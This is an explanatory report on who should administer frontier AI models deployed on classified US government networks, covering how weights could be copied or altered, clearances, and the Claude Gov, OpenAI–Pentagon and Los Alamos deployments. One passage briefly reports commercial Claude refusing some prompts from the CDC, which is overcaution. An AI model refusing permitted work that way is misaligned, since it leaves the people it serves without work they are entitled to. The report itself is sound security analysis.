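# Who should operate frontier AI models in government facilities: the developer's cleared engineers or the host's staff?

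## What does running a frontier model in a customer's facility involve?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most people use such a model over the internet, by sending requests to a data centre that the developer (the company that trained the model) owns or rents. Government bodies that handle secret material generally can't work that way, because the material isn't allowed to leave the networks built for it. Instead, the developer delivers a copy of the model, which runs inside a government building or in a closed-off part of a commercial cloud. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon labelled it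 a supply chain risk.

The machines then need operators to start the model, install fixes, create accounts and diagnose slowdowns. Operators might work for the developer, the government, or another company that the government has hired. The choice matters because operators need administrator access, meaning accounts or physical access that override the limits on ordinary users. An administrator may be able to copy the model, alter it, or read what other people ask it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the American rules for contractors who do classified work, defines a "privileged user" as someone "authorized (and, therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Deciding whom to trust with this access is harder than authorising an account, and the developer and its customer may well decide differently.

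### The weights

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in one or more files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the size for a frontier model of that time in the terabytes. A few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a dishonest employee could in principle carry the weights out of a facility. When OpenAI supplied a model to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, its representatives brought the weights in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, as Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

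Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids those costs but still needs processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures for models long since surpassed, but the gap between training and running costs still makes a copy worth stealing.

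The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, use filters to catch some of what gets past the training, and monitor how people use the model. Only the training carries over to a stolen copy, and whoever holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. This is why RAND treated theft as a possible national security matter as well as a commercial one, with cyberattacks and biotechnology among the areas of concern.

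No one can take back a stolen copy of the weights. RAND wrote that by 2024 a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, a rival could match a stolen model after two years with an eighth of the original computing power, so the stolen model would lose its commercial value fairly fast. It would stay dangerous for longer, because a model that can help someone break into a power company can still do so when better models exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, which a competitor may use in its next model.

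Weights are easier to contain than know-how, which people carry in their heads and spread through conversation. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and their size makes copying easier to notice. Each installation at a customer's site reduces this advantage slightly, because it adds another place to guard and another group of people with access.

### One request from start to finish

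Serving a model means loading its weights onto processors and running the model to answer requests. Suppose an analyst wants a summary of a forty-page report. The analyst logs in at a workstation and pastes the report into an application that looks like a commercial chatbot. The application adds other material, such as standing instructions or documents from the agency's databases, and sends everything over the local network to the serving system.

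A filter may check the analyst's request. Filters are programs, often smaller AI models, that score requests for signs of misuse. Depending on its settings, a filter can block a request or only record the score. The serving software then puts the request in a queue with everyone else's, breaks the text into tokens and sends them to the processors, which already have the weights in memory. The processors are specialised chips, and a large system has many of them. The Venado supercomputer, which runs OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, contains 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The processors run the tokens through the weights to produce one new token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The software turns the tokens back into words, a filter may check those too, and the answer goes back to the analyst. A log records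 who asked and when, and often the full text of the question and the answer.

The analyst never touches the weights, but someone put them on the storage system and gave the serving software permission to read them, and someone can open the log.

In a developer's ordinary commercial service, one company controls nearly every part of the system. Inside a government facility, different organisations can control separate parts, such as the filter. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block anything. Under OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, OpenAI continues to run and update the filters (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026).

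### Networks cut off from the outside

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to other outside networks. In a classified cloud region, a cloud company applies a similar idea on a larger scale by setting aside a group of data centres for secret work and separating them from its public ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret region, with round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. Google sells an air-gapped cloud that runs on the customer's premises and, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, needs no connection to Google.

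The developer's engineers can't log in from their ordinary offices to diagnose problems. They must either travel to a room with a terminal on the closed network or talk a local administrator through the repair without seeing the screen. Someone also has to carry in updates by hand. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, lists manual updating among the weaknesses of air gaps because it takes more effort and administrators can become lax about it.

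Replacing the model takes longer still. The court found that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must instead train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it for operations. A flaw that the developer has already fixed for its commercial customers may therefore remain on the closed network until the replacement is approved.

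The air gap also blocks traffic in the other direction. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them. The district court later treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic lacked this control because the network was closed and other people ran the machines. If its own employees had administered the system from inside the closed network, they could have done at least some of those things.

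### Clearances

Anyone who works on such a network needs a personal clearance, which means the government has found them eligible for access to classified information up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Investigators examine the person's history, and officials then judge their loyalty, character and reliability. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA)'s *FAQs* states that people who are not US citizens cannot hold a clearance, though in rare cases they can receive a limited authorisation. This rules out many engineers at AI companies. Only the government can grant or revoke a clearance. A second set of DCSA's *FAQS* explains that a single office decides the cases of the Pentagon's military, civilian and industry personnel. The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear laboratories, issues its own equivalents. Because the same office decides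 the cases of a developer's engineer and a Pentagon systems administrator, a clearance by itself is little help in judging which of them is the safer choice.

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but access also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. The Code of Federal Regulations defines need-to-know as a determination, by someone who already holds the information lawfully, that the person requires it for a particular task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains the serving software therefore has no right to browse the analysts' questions out of curiosity, although the system's design may allow it. These rules apply to classified information, whereas the weights of a commercial model are primarily a company's trade secret. Who may read the weights therefore has to be settled by the contract and by the permissions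 that administrators set on the machines.

Companies also need a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that the company itself, as distinct from any person in it, is eligible for classified work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply on its own behalf, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company must exist under American law and be free of foreign ownership or influence serious enough to worry the government, and certain senior officials must hold clearances themselves. Until the company is approved, its employees may not see classified information on its behalf, even if they hold clearances. It needs a further approval to store classified material. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.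 A developer needs all this if it wants its own engineers to operate the model, but not if it only hands over the model and its staff never see classified material.

### Three arrangements

The simplest way to classify deployments is by who employs the operators. In a developer-run deployment, they work for the company that trained the model. In a government-run deployment, they are public employees. In an integrator-run deployment, they work for a contractor, such as Palantir or a cloud company, that builds the model into the customer's systems and may also run those systems. Government-run and integrator-run deployments are both host-run because the operators work for the customer or its contractor.

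| Arrangement | Who employs the operators | Who pays them | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run | The developer | The developer, usually out of its contract fees | The developer |
| Government-run | The agency that uses the model | The agency, from public funds | The agency, under public employment rules |
| Integrator-run | A contractor or cloud company | The integrator, out of its contract fees | The integrator |

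The government can revoke the clearance of anyone in the table, which ends that person's classified work, but the employer decides whether the person keeps the job. An integrator can fire an operator but has no power over the clearance. The table's categories also overlap in practice. Triad National Security, a company, manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy, so even the staff of a government laboratory need not be civil servants.

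Developers and other organisations often share the work of running a model. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* offers customers a system operated by Google, a trusted partner or both, and lets them specify the operators' citizenship and clearances. Anthropic offered the Pentagon "continuing support from our engineers" during a transition away from its models, though other organisations ran the systems that hosted those models. OpenAI's agreement provides for forward-deployed engineers, who are employees of the developer working alongside the customer, often on its premises. OpenAI describes them as "helping the government", which could mean anything from giving advice to holding the administrator passwords. The difference matters greatly when comparing risks, because an adviser who watches an administrator work may learn a lot about the customer's work but cannot copy the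 weights without the administrator's help.

### Three standards of comparison

The first thing to compare is insider exposure, meaning how many people could copy or alter the model and how likely any of them is to do it. An insider is someone who misuses authorised access, even unintentionally, since the federal definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". That definition applies to contractors, but a government employee with the same access poses the same risk. The second is accountability, meaning whether anyone can detect misuse, trace it to a person, and hold an organisation responsible. The third is customer sovereignty, meaning the customer's ability to use, inspect, change and keep running the system without the developer's consent.

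An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. Host-run Claude gave the Pentagon a lot of sovereignty, because Anthropic could not watch the model or switch it off. For the same reason, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its ban on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the developer's engineers ran the model, the developer could see more, but it could also interfere, which Pentagon officials said they feared. The weights would stay with the developer's own employees, but those employees would be closer to the customer's secrets.

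Even a safeguard can make one standard easier to meet and another harder. Two-person control requires two authorised people to act together on any sensitive action, which makes theft by one person harder. But if one of the two must come from the developer, the customer can't take that action alone, and a dispute between the two organisations could delay an urgent repair.

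## Who runs the deployed models today?

Outsiders have to piece together who runs these systems from court records, company announcements and heavily redacted contracts. It is fairly clear that Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon and other organisations ran them. OpenAI kept more of the work for itself in its own Pentagon agreement, but did not say in its announcement who administers the servers. Los Alamos laboratory staff appear to run the supercomputer that holds OpenAI's model. For most of the companies the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in 2026, little is public beyond their names.

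### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a family of Claude models for national security users. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "Anthropic partner platforms", meaning other companies' products that include Claude. One of these is Maven, a toolkit that the data-analysis company Palantir supplies to the military. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described Claude as already in use on classified networks as part of Maven. An officer who uses Claude through Maven is using Palantir's software, and would presumably report a fault to Palantir first.

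Anthropic did at least some of its Pentagon work through another company. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A prime contractor deals with the government directly and buys what it needs from other companies. The court found that Anthropic's only role in putting models on Pentagon systems was to provide the model, either to the department or to a prime contractor.

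When the cloud companies and the Pentagon test a new model, they check its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise this evaluation, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The model cannot change on its own once it is in operation.

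The court's account of Anthropic's limited role relies on evidence from Anthropic, but it deserves more weight than a company's description of itself usually would because the government had strong reason to contest it. Michael's memo had justified the ban on Anthropic partly by warning that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence of a technical means to do this and backed away from the claim. However, the finding is weaker evidence of who can disable or alter Claude. It remains unclear whether Palantir's employees, a cloud company or the Pentagon's own staff administer each platform.

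Anthropic was in this position even though it held a Top Secret facility clearance, which means at least a few of its senior people must have held clearances too. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, also authorised Claude for cloud systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to rate how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified material, and Level 6 covers secret data. The government had approved the company, some of its people and its product, but none of those approvals gave Anthropic access to the machines.

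Anthropic's employees still had a good deal of contact with the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet had sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis, and to forecast the risks of upcoming models. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and the Pentagon's plans for AI.

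Commenting on the papers, Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies how data and machine learning affect military conflict, told The Intercept that the labs' staff were far more closely integrated into the Pentagon's AI development than outsiders had understood. That seems right about planning and product design. But it is compatible with the court's finding, because a company can help a customer decide what to build without taking any part in running it afterwards.

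Anthropic had more control over Claude in its commercial service, but it still needed other companies' help to solve a problem for one federal agency. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

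How much of the Claude Gov installation survives is unclear. The government had used two separate laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) records that a court provisionally blocked one designation later that month. An appeals court upheld the other in September. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, still used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban.

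By May, the National Security Agency was reportedly also using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. Breaking Defense did not report who hosts or administers it there. The arrangement may be quite different from the one for Claude Gov, so the court's findings about Claude Gov may not all apply to Mythos.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. For staffing, the main difference is how much work OpenAI continues to do after delivering the model. It runs its own safety stack (training, filters and monitoring) and keeps "full discretion" over it, deploys the model only in the cloud, and sends cleared employees to work with the customer.

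Someone has to be inside a closed network to run a safety stack there, and the public description of OpenAI's role fits two possible arrangements. In one, a cleared OpenAI employee has an account on the serving system and installs each new filter, which makes that employee an administrator of at least part of the system. In the other, an administrator who works for the host installs whatever OpenAI sends, so OpenAI depends on someone else to load its updates. OpenAI could fairly describe either arrangement as running the stack.

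The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February under which OpenAI will embed engineers in the military to help government employees put the system in place and use it. The engineers can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function, and to other military headquarters. This sounds more like user support than server administration, because helping officers fit the model into their planning requires being where they are, while looking after servers requires only a terminal on the right network. Still, putting a system in place could include configuring the serving software, which normally requires administrator access.

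The amendment's "System Oversight" section is the most likely to settle the matter, but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. However, when The Intercept published its report in September 2026, the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

It is also unclear how far the released documents can be trusted. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that an updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, requested "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model would hardly ever decline a user's request. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that this was a draft and that OpenAI had never agreed to such a clause. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew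 the confirmation hours later. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same label, though that version may have differed from the published text.

The dispute casts less doubt on the clause about embedded engineers, which comes from a different document and matches what OpenAI announced a day later. The disputed request is also useful evidence, even if it never got beyond a draft. Pentagon officials who wanted a more compliant model asked OpenAI to supply one, and they don't seem to have expected their own administrators to adjust the model's refusals after delivery. This fits OpenAI's account that it controls the safety stack.

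Because the agreement restricts the models to the cloud, the cloud company's employees are also involved. In a commercial cloud, that company owns the computers, and its staff replace failed drives, control who enters the building and maintain the underlying software that customers' programs run on. OpenAI did not name the cloud company in its announcement. It described the restriction as a precaution against autonomous weapons. The agreement does not allow models on edge devices, which are computers at the point of use, such as one aboard a drone.

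The same restriction affects who can take or copy the weights. If the Pentagon had the model on its own servers, its technicians could remove a drive or make a copy without asking anyone outside the government. In a commercial cloud, they would generally need the cloud company's cooperation. The agreement therefore differs from an on-premises installation, even if users see the same chat window.

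OpenAI also plans a role for cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study how to make a model behave as its developer intends. It describes them as "in the loop" and expects them to help improve the systems over time. OpenAI has not specified whether they would have direct access to the filters' records or only read reports that the customer chooses to pass on.

In an update on 2 March, OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement. The current agreement is therefore evidence only about the military commands. The intelligence agencies have the most secretive networks and might well insist on different staffing.

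### The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has the clearest public example of a frontier model on a machine that the customer's side owns and houses. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the partnership the same day and planned to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

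OpenAI's people delivered the weights for o3 in May 2025, and Vox reported that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research, which cut off a number of projects that had been using it. The move must also have reduced the number of people who could service the system, because an engineer without the right clearance, who could have helped with the installation in May, could no longer log in to fix a problem.

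It is less certain who has operated the model since then. Joshua Keating, the Vox reporter, described the delivery of the weights but not who installed them or who holds the administrator accounts. Most of what Keating saw on a visit in January 2026 suggests that the laboratory is in charge. Venado stands in a large hall with other laboratory supercomputers, under Gary Grider, a laboratory director for high-performance computing. Grider described how demand for the model had grown after installation. Laboratory officials decided who could try the model, and they did not let Keating ask it anything.

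The cleared OpenAI researchers appear to have a narrower job. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for the laboratories' nuclear security work, along with advice on AI safety. A use case is a type of work, such as predicting how plutonium ages, and a researcher can review one in a meeting. Neither task requires an account on Venado. The same researchers could also help with repairs, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has mentioned this in its announcements.

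Microsoft's role is harder to determine. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure. Microsoft's staff would maintain the machines in a Microsoft data centre, but Venado, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as an HPE Cray system, is in the laboratory's own building. Microsoft may have helped adapt the serving software to an unfamiliar machine, or its role may have been mainly commercial.

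If laboratory staff do run the model, they probably work for Triad, the contractor that manages Los Alamos. "Host-run" therefore describes Venado better than "government-run", which would suggest that public employment rules apply to its administrators. The government controls them mainly through its contract with Triad and its power over clearances.

Because the machine is shared, many of its users also work at a different institution from its operators. A physicist at Sandia or Livermore may depend on administrators at Los Alamos. Host staff can be strangers to the people whose questions pass through their system, much as a developer's engineers would be.

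The number of such installations may grow. Vox reported plans for two more AI supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less secret science. If OpenAI or another developer puts a model on both, the laboratory will have more copies of frontier weights to guard, on networks that need different clearances and perhaps different administrators.

### The other agreements for classified networks

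On 1 May 2026 the War Department greatly expanded the number of companies supplying AI for its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will deploy AI on those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection (a young AI company backed by Nvidia), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which according to Breaking Defense is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

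The companies on that list did not necessarily have models running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already under contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would become available or what, if anything, it would pay. The companies still negotiating may not yet have agreed with the Pentagon on who would operate their models.

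The list mixes several kinds of business, so it is harder to tell who "the developer" is. When Michael explained the agreements on television, he mentioned open-source providers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An infrastructure company can host another company's model, and its employees then have physical access regardless of the developer's contract. If the model is open-source, an operator who copies the weights has stolen very little, because anyone can already download them. But the operator could still read the users' questions or quietly replace the model with an altered version, so the customer has just as much reason to care who holds the passwords.

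Google belongs to two of these groups because it trains frontier models and sells the machines to run them on. Customers of Google Distributed Cloud, the company's air-gapped product, choose who operates it. If a customer chose Google and installed a Google model, the same company would employ the people who trained the model and the people who maintain the hardware, which would be the most complete form of developer-run deployment inside a government building. If the customer chose a partner instead, the same product with the same model would be host-run. The product name alone therefore can't be used to identify who operates a particular deployment.

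In Amazon's Top Secret region, Amazon's cleared staff maintain the cloud itself, while a customer or contractor that rents computers there can install a model and administer the serving software. Depending on how Amazon has set up the service, its staff may have no ordinary way to open a customer's files, but they are still closest to the hardware. A developer that wants only its own engineers near the weights would have to bring its own machines or trust Amazon's controls.

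The other companies' staff also have advisory work under the 2025 agreements. Google, for example, agreed to run seminars on the responsible use of AI and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology, according to The Intercept. Google employees therefore meet with military planners, sometimes for classified discussions. Like Anthropic's exercises and briefings, these duties are weak evidence of who staffs the later classified deployments, because a developer's employees can visit a customer often without ever working on its servers.

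Michael also said the Pentagon signed so many companies because it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He plainly had Anthropic in mind. Having several suppliers lets the Pentagon replace one that it falls out with. It also means more sets of weights on government networks, and possibly a different division of labour for each. An administrator on a shared platform could end up responsible for models from rival developers, none of which would be keen to have another's engineers run its models. That gives a customer with many suppliers a practical reason to prefer a neutral host, although no Pentagon official has given this as a reason for the arrangements so far.

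In the table below, whoever "hosts" a model provides the machines, and whoever "operates" it administers the software that serves it. A dash means the answer is unclear from the public accounts.

| Deployment | Who hosts | Who operates | What the developer's staff do | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Cloud companies and other partners | The Pentagon or its contractors, without Anthropic | Supply each model and respond to feedback | Which host runs which platform, and how much remains in use |
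| Mythos at the National Security Agency | — | — | Advise agencies on its use | Whether it follows the Claude Gov pattern |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | A cloud company that OpenAI did not name | OpenAI runs the safety stack; the rest — | Help government employees set up and use the system; advise on safety | Who administers the servers |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Probably laboratory staff, who work for a contractor | Delivered the weights; review use cases and advise on safety | Who holds the administrator accounts, and what Microsoft does |
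| A model on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | The customer, on its own premises | Google, a partner, or both | Varies with the customer's choice | Which option a given customer has chosen |
| A model in Amazon's Top Secret region | Amazon, with cleared American staff | Varies with the customer's contract | Varies with the model | Who administers a given model |
| Other companies in the May 2026 agreements | — | — | — | Whether each model is running yet |

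## Which jobs let a person copy or alter the weights, and how many people hold them?

Job titles don't reliably show who could take a model. An engineer on a military base may only teach officers to write better prompts, while a storage technician in another building has a complete copy of the weights. A more useful approach is to follow the operators' work from the arrival of the weights to the disposal of the last drive and look at what each job lets a person access.

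Anyone who can read the weights can copy them, but replacing them with an altered version requires write access to wherever they are held. The table describes an ordinary installation, in which the storage system keeps the weights encrypted, the serving machines decrypt them for use, and a log records the full text of users' requests, or prompts. "Host" means either the government's staff or an integrator's.

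| Job | Access to the weights | Access to users' prompts | Who could employ the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving and loading the weights | Copy and alter, with the key | None | Developer or host |
| Administering machines and storage | Copy and alter | Yes | Host, developer or cloud company |
| Holding encryption keys | None alone; copy and alter if the person can also reach the files | None alone; yes if the person can also reach the log | Developer, host or cloud company |
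| Configuring the serving software | Usually copy; can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights | Yes | Developer or host |
| Diagnosing faults | None from routine readings; copy and alter with administrator access | None from routine readings; yes with administrator access | Developer, host or hardware supplier |
| Reading logs | None | Yes | Host, or the developer if the customer agrees |
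| Replacing a model | Copy and alter | None | Developer or host |
| Backing up | Copy, if the backup includes the weights | Yes, if the backup includes the log | Host or developer |
| Disposing of drives | Copy, if the drive is still readable | Yes, if the drive is readable and held the log | Host or cloud company |

### From delivery to storage

If the developer encrypts the drives, as it could for a delivery like the one to Los Alamos, the courier who carries them in can't read the weights without the key. Whoever loads the weights needs the key and permission to write to the storage system. The developer can send someone to load them and then leave, so loading alone is no reason to keep its engineers on site.

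Security checks on arrival can increase the number of people with access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules for protecting models against the most capable foreign governments. The rules would keep all outside data on separate staging machines until it passes screening. A customer that treated incoming weights this way would temporarily have an extra copy. Its staff would probably have to decrypt that copy to inspect it properly, so the staging machine's administrator could access it too.

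Administrators of the machines and storage have the most power over the weights. They decide which accounts can open which files, can usually grant themselves the same permissions, and often control the machines that hold the log. Encrypted storage doesn't keep them from reading the weights, because the processors must decrypt the weights to use them. Newer chips can hide the weights even from administrators, which would leave far fewer people with access. But Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still fall short of what their rules require. A cloud company's technicians may be unable to read the encrypted drives they replace, but they also have physical access to the processors.

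A key-holder controls which people and machines can decrypt the weights. According to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024), the National Security Agency (NSA) advises organisations to encrypt weights, outputs and logs, and to store the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to keep keys from being copied. Reading a stored copy of the weights requires both the encrypted files and the key, so neither person can do it alone if one controls the files and the other controls the key.

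The developer could keep this job even if the host did everything else. That would protect spare copies, backups and discarded drives. It would protect the live system less, because a serving machine's administrator no longer needs the key-holder once the machine has decrypted the weights. The customer might also need the developer's help to restart the model after a power cut.

### Keeping the model running

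Configuring the serving software gives a person nearly as much power as administering the machines. The software must read the weights to run the model, so a person who can change the software can generally use its permissions to read them too. RAND defines "sensitive interactions" to include any code that can access the weights and any configuration file that affects the system's security. By that definition, someone can count as having access to the weights without ever opening the file. A person who configures the software can also change how the model behaves without altering the weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or switching off a filter.

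The design of the filters determines whether the people who maintain them can reach the weights. If a filter runs on its own machine and receives only text, its maintainer can read prompts but not weights. If it runs inside the serving software, its maintainer may have access to both. In its public description of its Pentagon safety stack, OpenAI does not specify which design it uses.

A customer can also have different people write and install the software. The third of RAND's five security levels is the lowest meant to stop insiders. At that level, authorised people work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and nobody can read the file directly. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. An engineer at the developer's headquarters could then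 write a fix, a reviewer could check it, and someone at the site could install it, so the developer wouldn't need to place anyone inside the facility.

Fault diagnosis often starts with readings such as temperature, memory use and error counts, which don't reveal weights or prompts. A harder fault may require administrator access to the machine that failed, and perhaps the prompt it was processing. The developer's engineers are likely to know the model's software best, so fault diagnosis is the job a customer has most reason to want them for.

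A visit from the developer's engineers may be enough for a repair. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, vendors and anyone else without the highest internal approval need a continuous escort in protected areas, and the site logs what they do. In a host-run facility, a visiting engineer from the developer would count as a vendor, so host staff would have to escort them throughout the repair. RAND's highest security level prioritizes security over availability so strongly that staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical fault, so the customer would have to tolerate a longer outage.

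Someone who only reads the logs can see prompts but not weights. The customer's security staff are the obvious choice to read them, because the prompts may contain classified material. The developer's employees would need the customer's agreement, clearances and a need-to-know. A separate log should record what the administrators do. RAND recommends keeping it in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. That is easier to guarantee if the administrators don't run that system themselves.

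### Replacements, backups and old drives

Whoever installs a replacement model has the same access as whoever loaded the original. The site may also hold two sets of weights for a time, because the old model has to keep working while the customer tests the new one. The installer chooses which file the service loads, so they could substitute an altered model for the approved one. The NSA recommends digital signatures to authenticate revisions to the data used in AI systems. Signatures can also confirm that a file of weights is the one the developer sent, but they don't stop anyone from copying it.

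Backups may not need to include the weights. The weights stay the same between releases and the developer has the original, whereas logs and settings change every day and may exist nowhere else. If the customer can wait for another delivery, it can leave the weights out of its backups so that the backup operator can't copy them. On a closed network, the wait could be so long that the customer prefers to keep a spare. RAND's third level allows a spare in principle, since it limits weights to a small number of centrally managed locations and forbids employees to make further copies for themselves.

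Drives keep their contents after they leave a machine, so whoever disposes of one may have a usable copy of some or all of the weights, unless the data was encrypted and the key no longer exists. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* lists secure deletion among the measures in official guidance on AI data. A drive may also hold secret prompts, so a classified facility will probably want its own staff to destroy old drives even if the developer runs everything else.

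### When the developer's engineers add to the total

Sending in the developer's engineers removes the risk from host insiders only if the host gives up both its administrator rights and its physical access to the machines. If the host keeps either, the engineers mostly add to the number of people who can reach the weights.

Administrator rights are easier to give up, since the host can close its staff's accounts. But a host may want an emergency account in case the developer's engineers are unavailable, and anyone who can open that account still counts as having access. Government security rules may also require some access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security standards for federal agencies, notes in a commentary reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues that insider-threat programmes must monitor individual employees' activity on government-owned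 classified computers. Monitoring software often needs extensive permissions on the machines it monitors. If the host's security office controls that software, it may be able to reach the weights even though none of its staff is listed as a model operator.

Physical access is harder for the host to give up because it usually owns or controls the building. Its guards hold keys, its electricians maintain the power supply, and its safety officers must be able to enter during a fire. The developer could put its machines in a locked cage and keep the only ordinary key. Host staff could still force their way in, but doing so unnoticed would be much harder, and an insider usually relies on appearing to do normal work. In a cloud deployment, the cloud company's technicians also have physical access.

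The developer can withdraw more easily than the host can. Anthropic has no access to the deployed Claude Gov models, so their operators could all come from the host's side. Anthropic's employees could still reach the original weights at the company, but they would have that access under any arrangement, so it makes sense to compare arrangements by counting only the people whom the government installation adds.

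Having the developer's engineers operate the model is even more likely to increase the number of people who can read prompts than the number who can copy or alter the weights. The customer's staff run the workstations and the network that carry the prompts, so some of them can probably read prompts no matter who operates the model.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how headcount affects risk. Suppose a site must staff one operator's post around the clock, or 168 hours a week. If each person works 36 hours a week, the post takes 4.7 people. Two-person control doubles the requirement to 336 hours, or 9.3 people, so the site needs a team of 10.

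Suppose 10 developer engineers could each take the weights alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of deliberately betraying the developer's trust. The chance that all 10 stay honest for a year is 0.999 to the 10th power, or about 99.0%, which leaves about a 1.0% chance of at least one betrayal. If 6 host administrators also keep their access, 16 people can reach the weights and the chance rises to about 1.6%. Over five years, the chance is about 4.9% for 10 people and 7.7% for 16.

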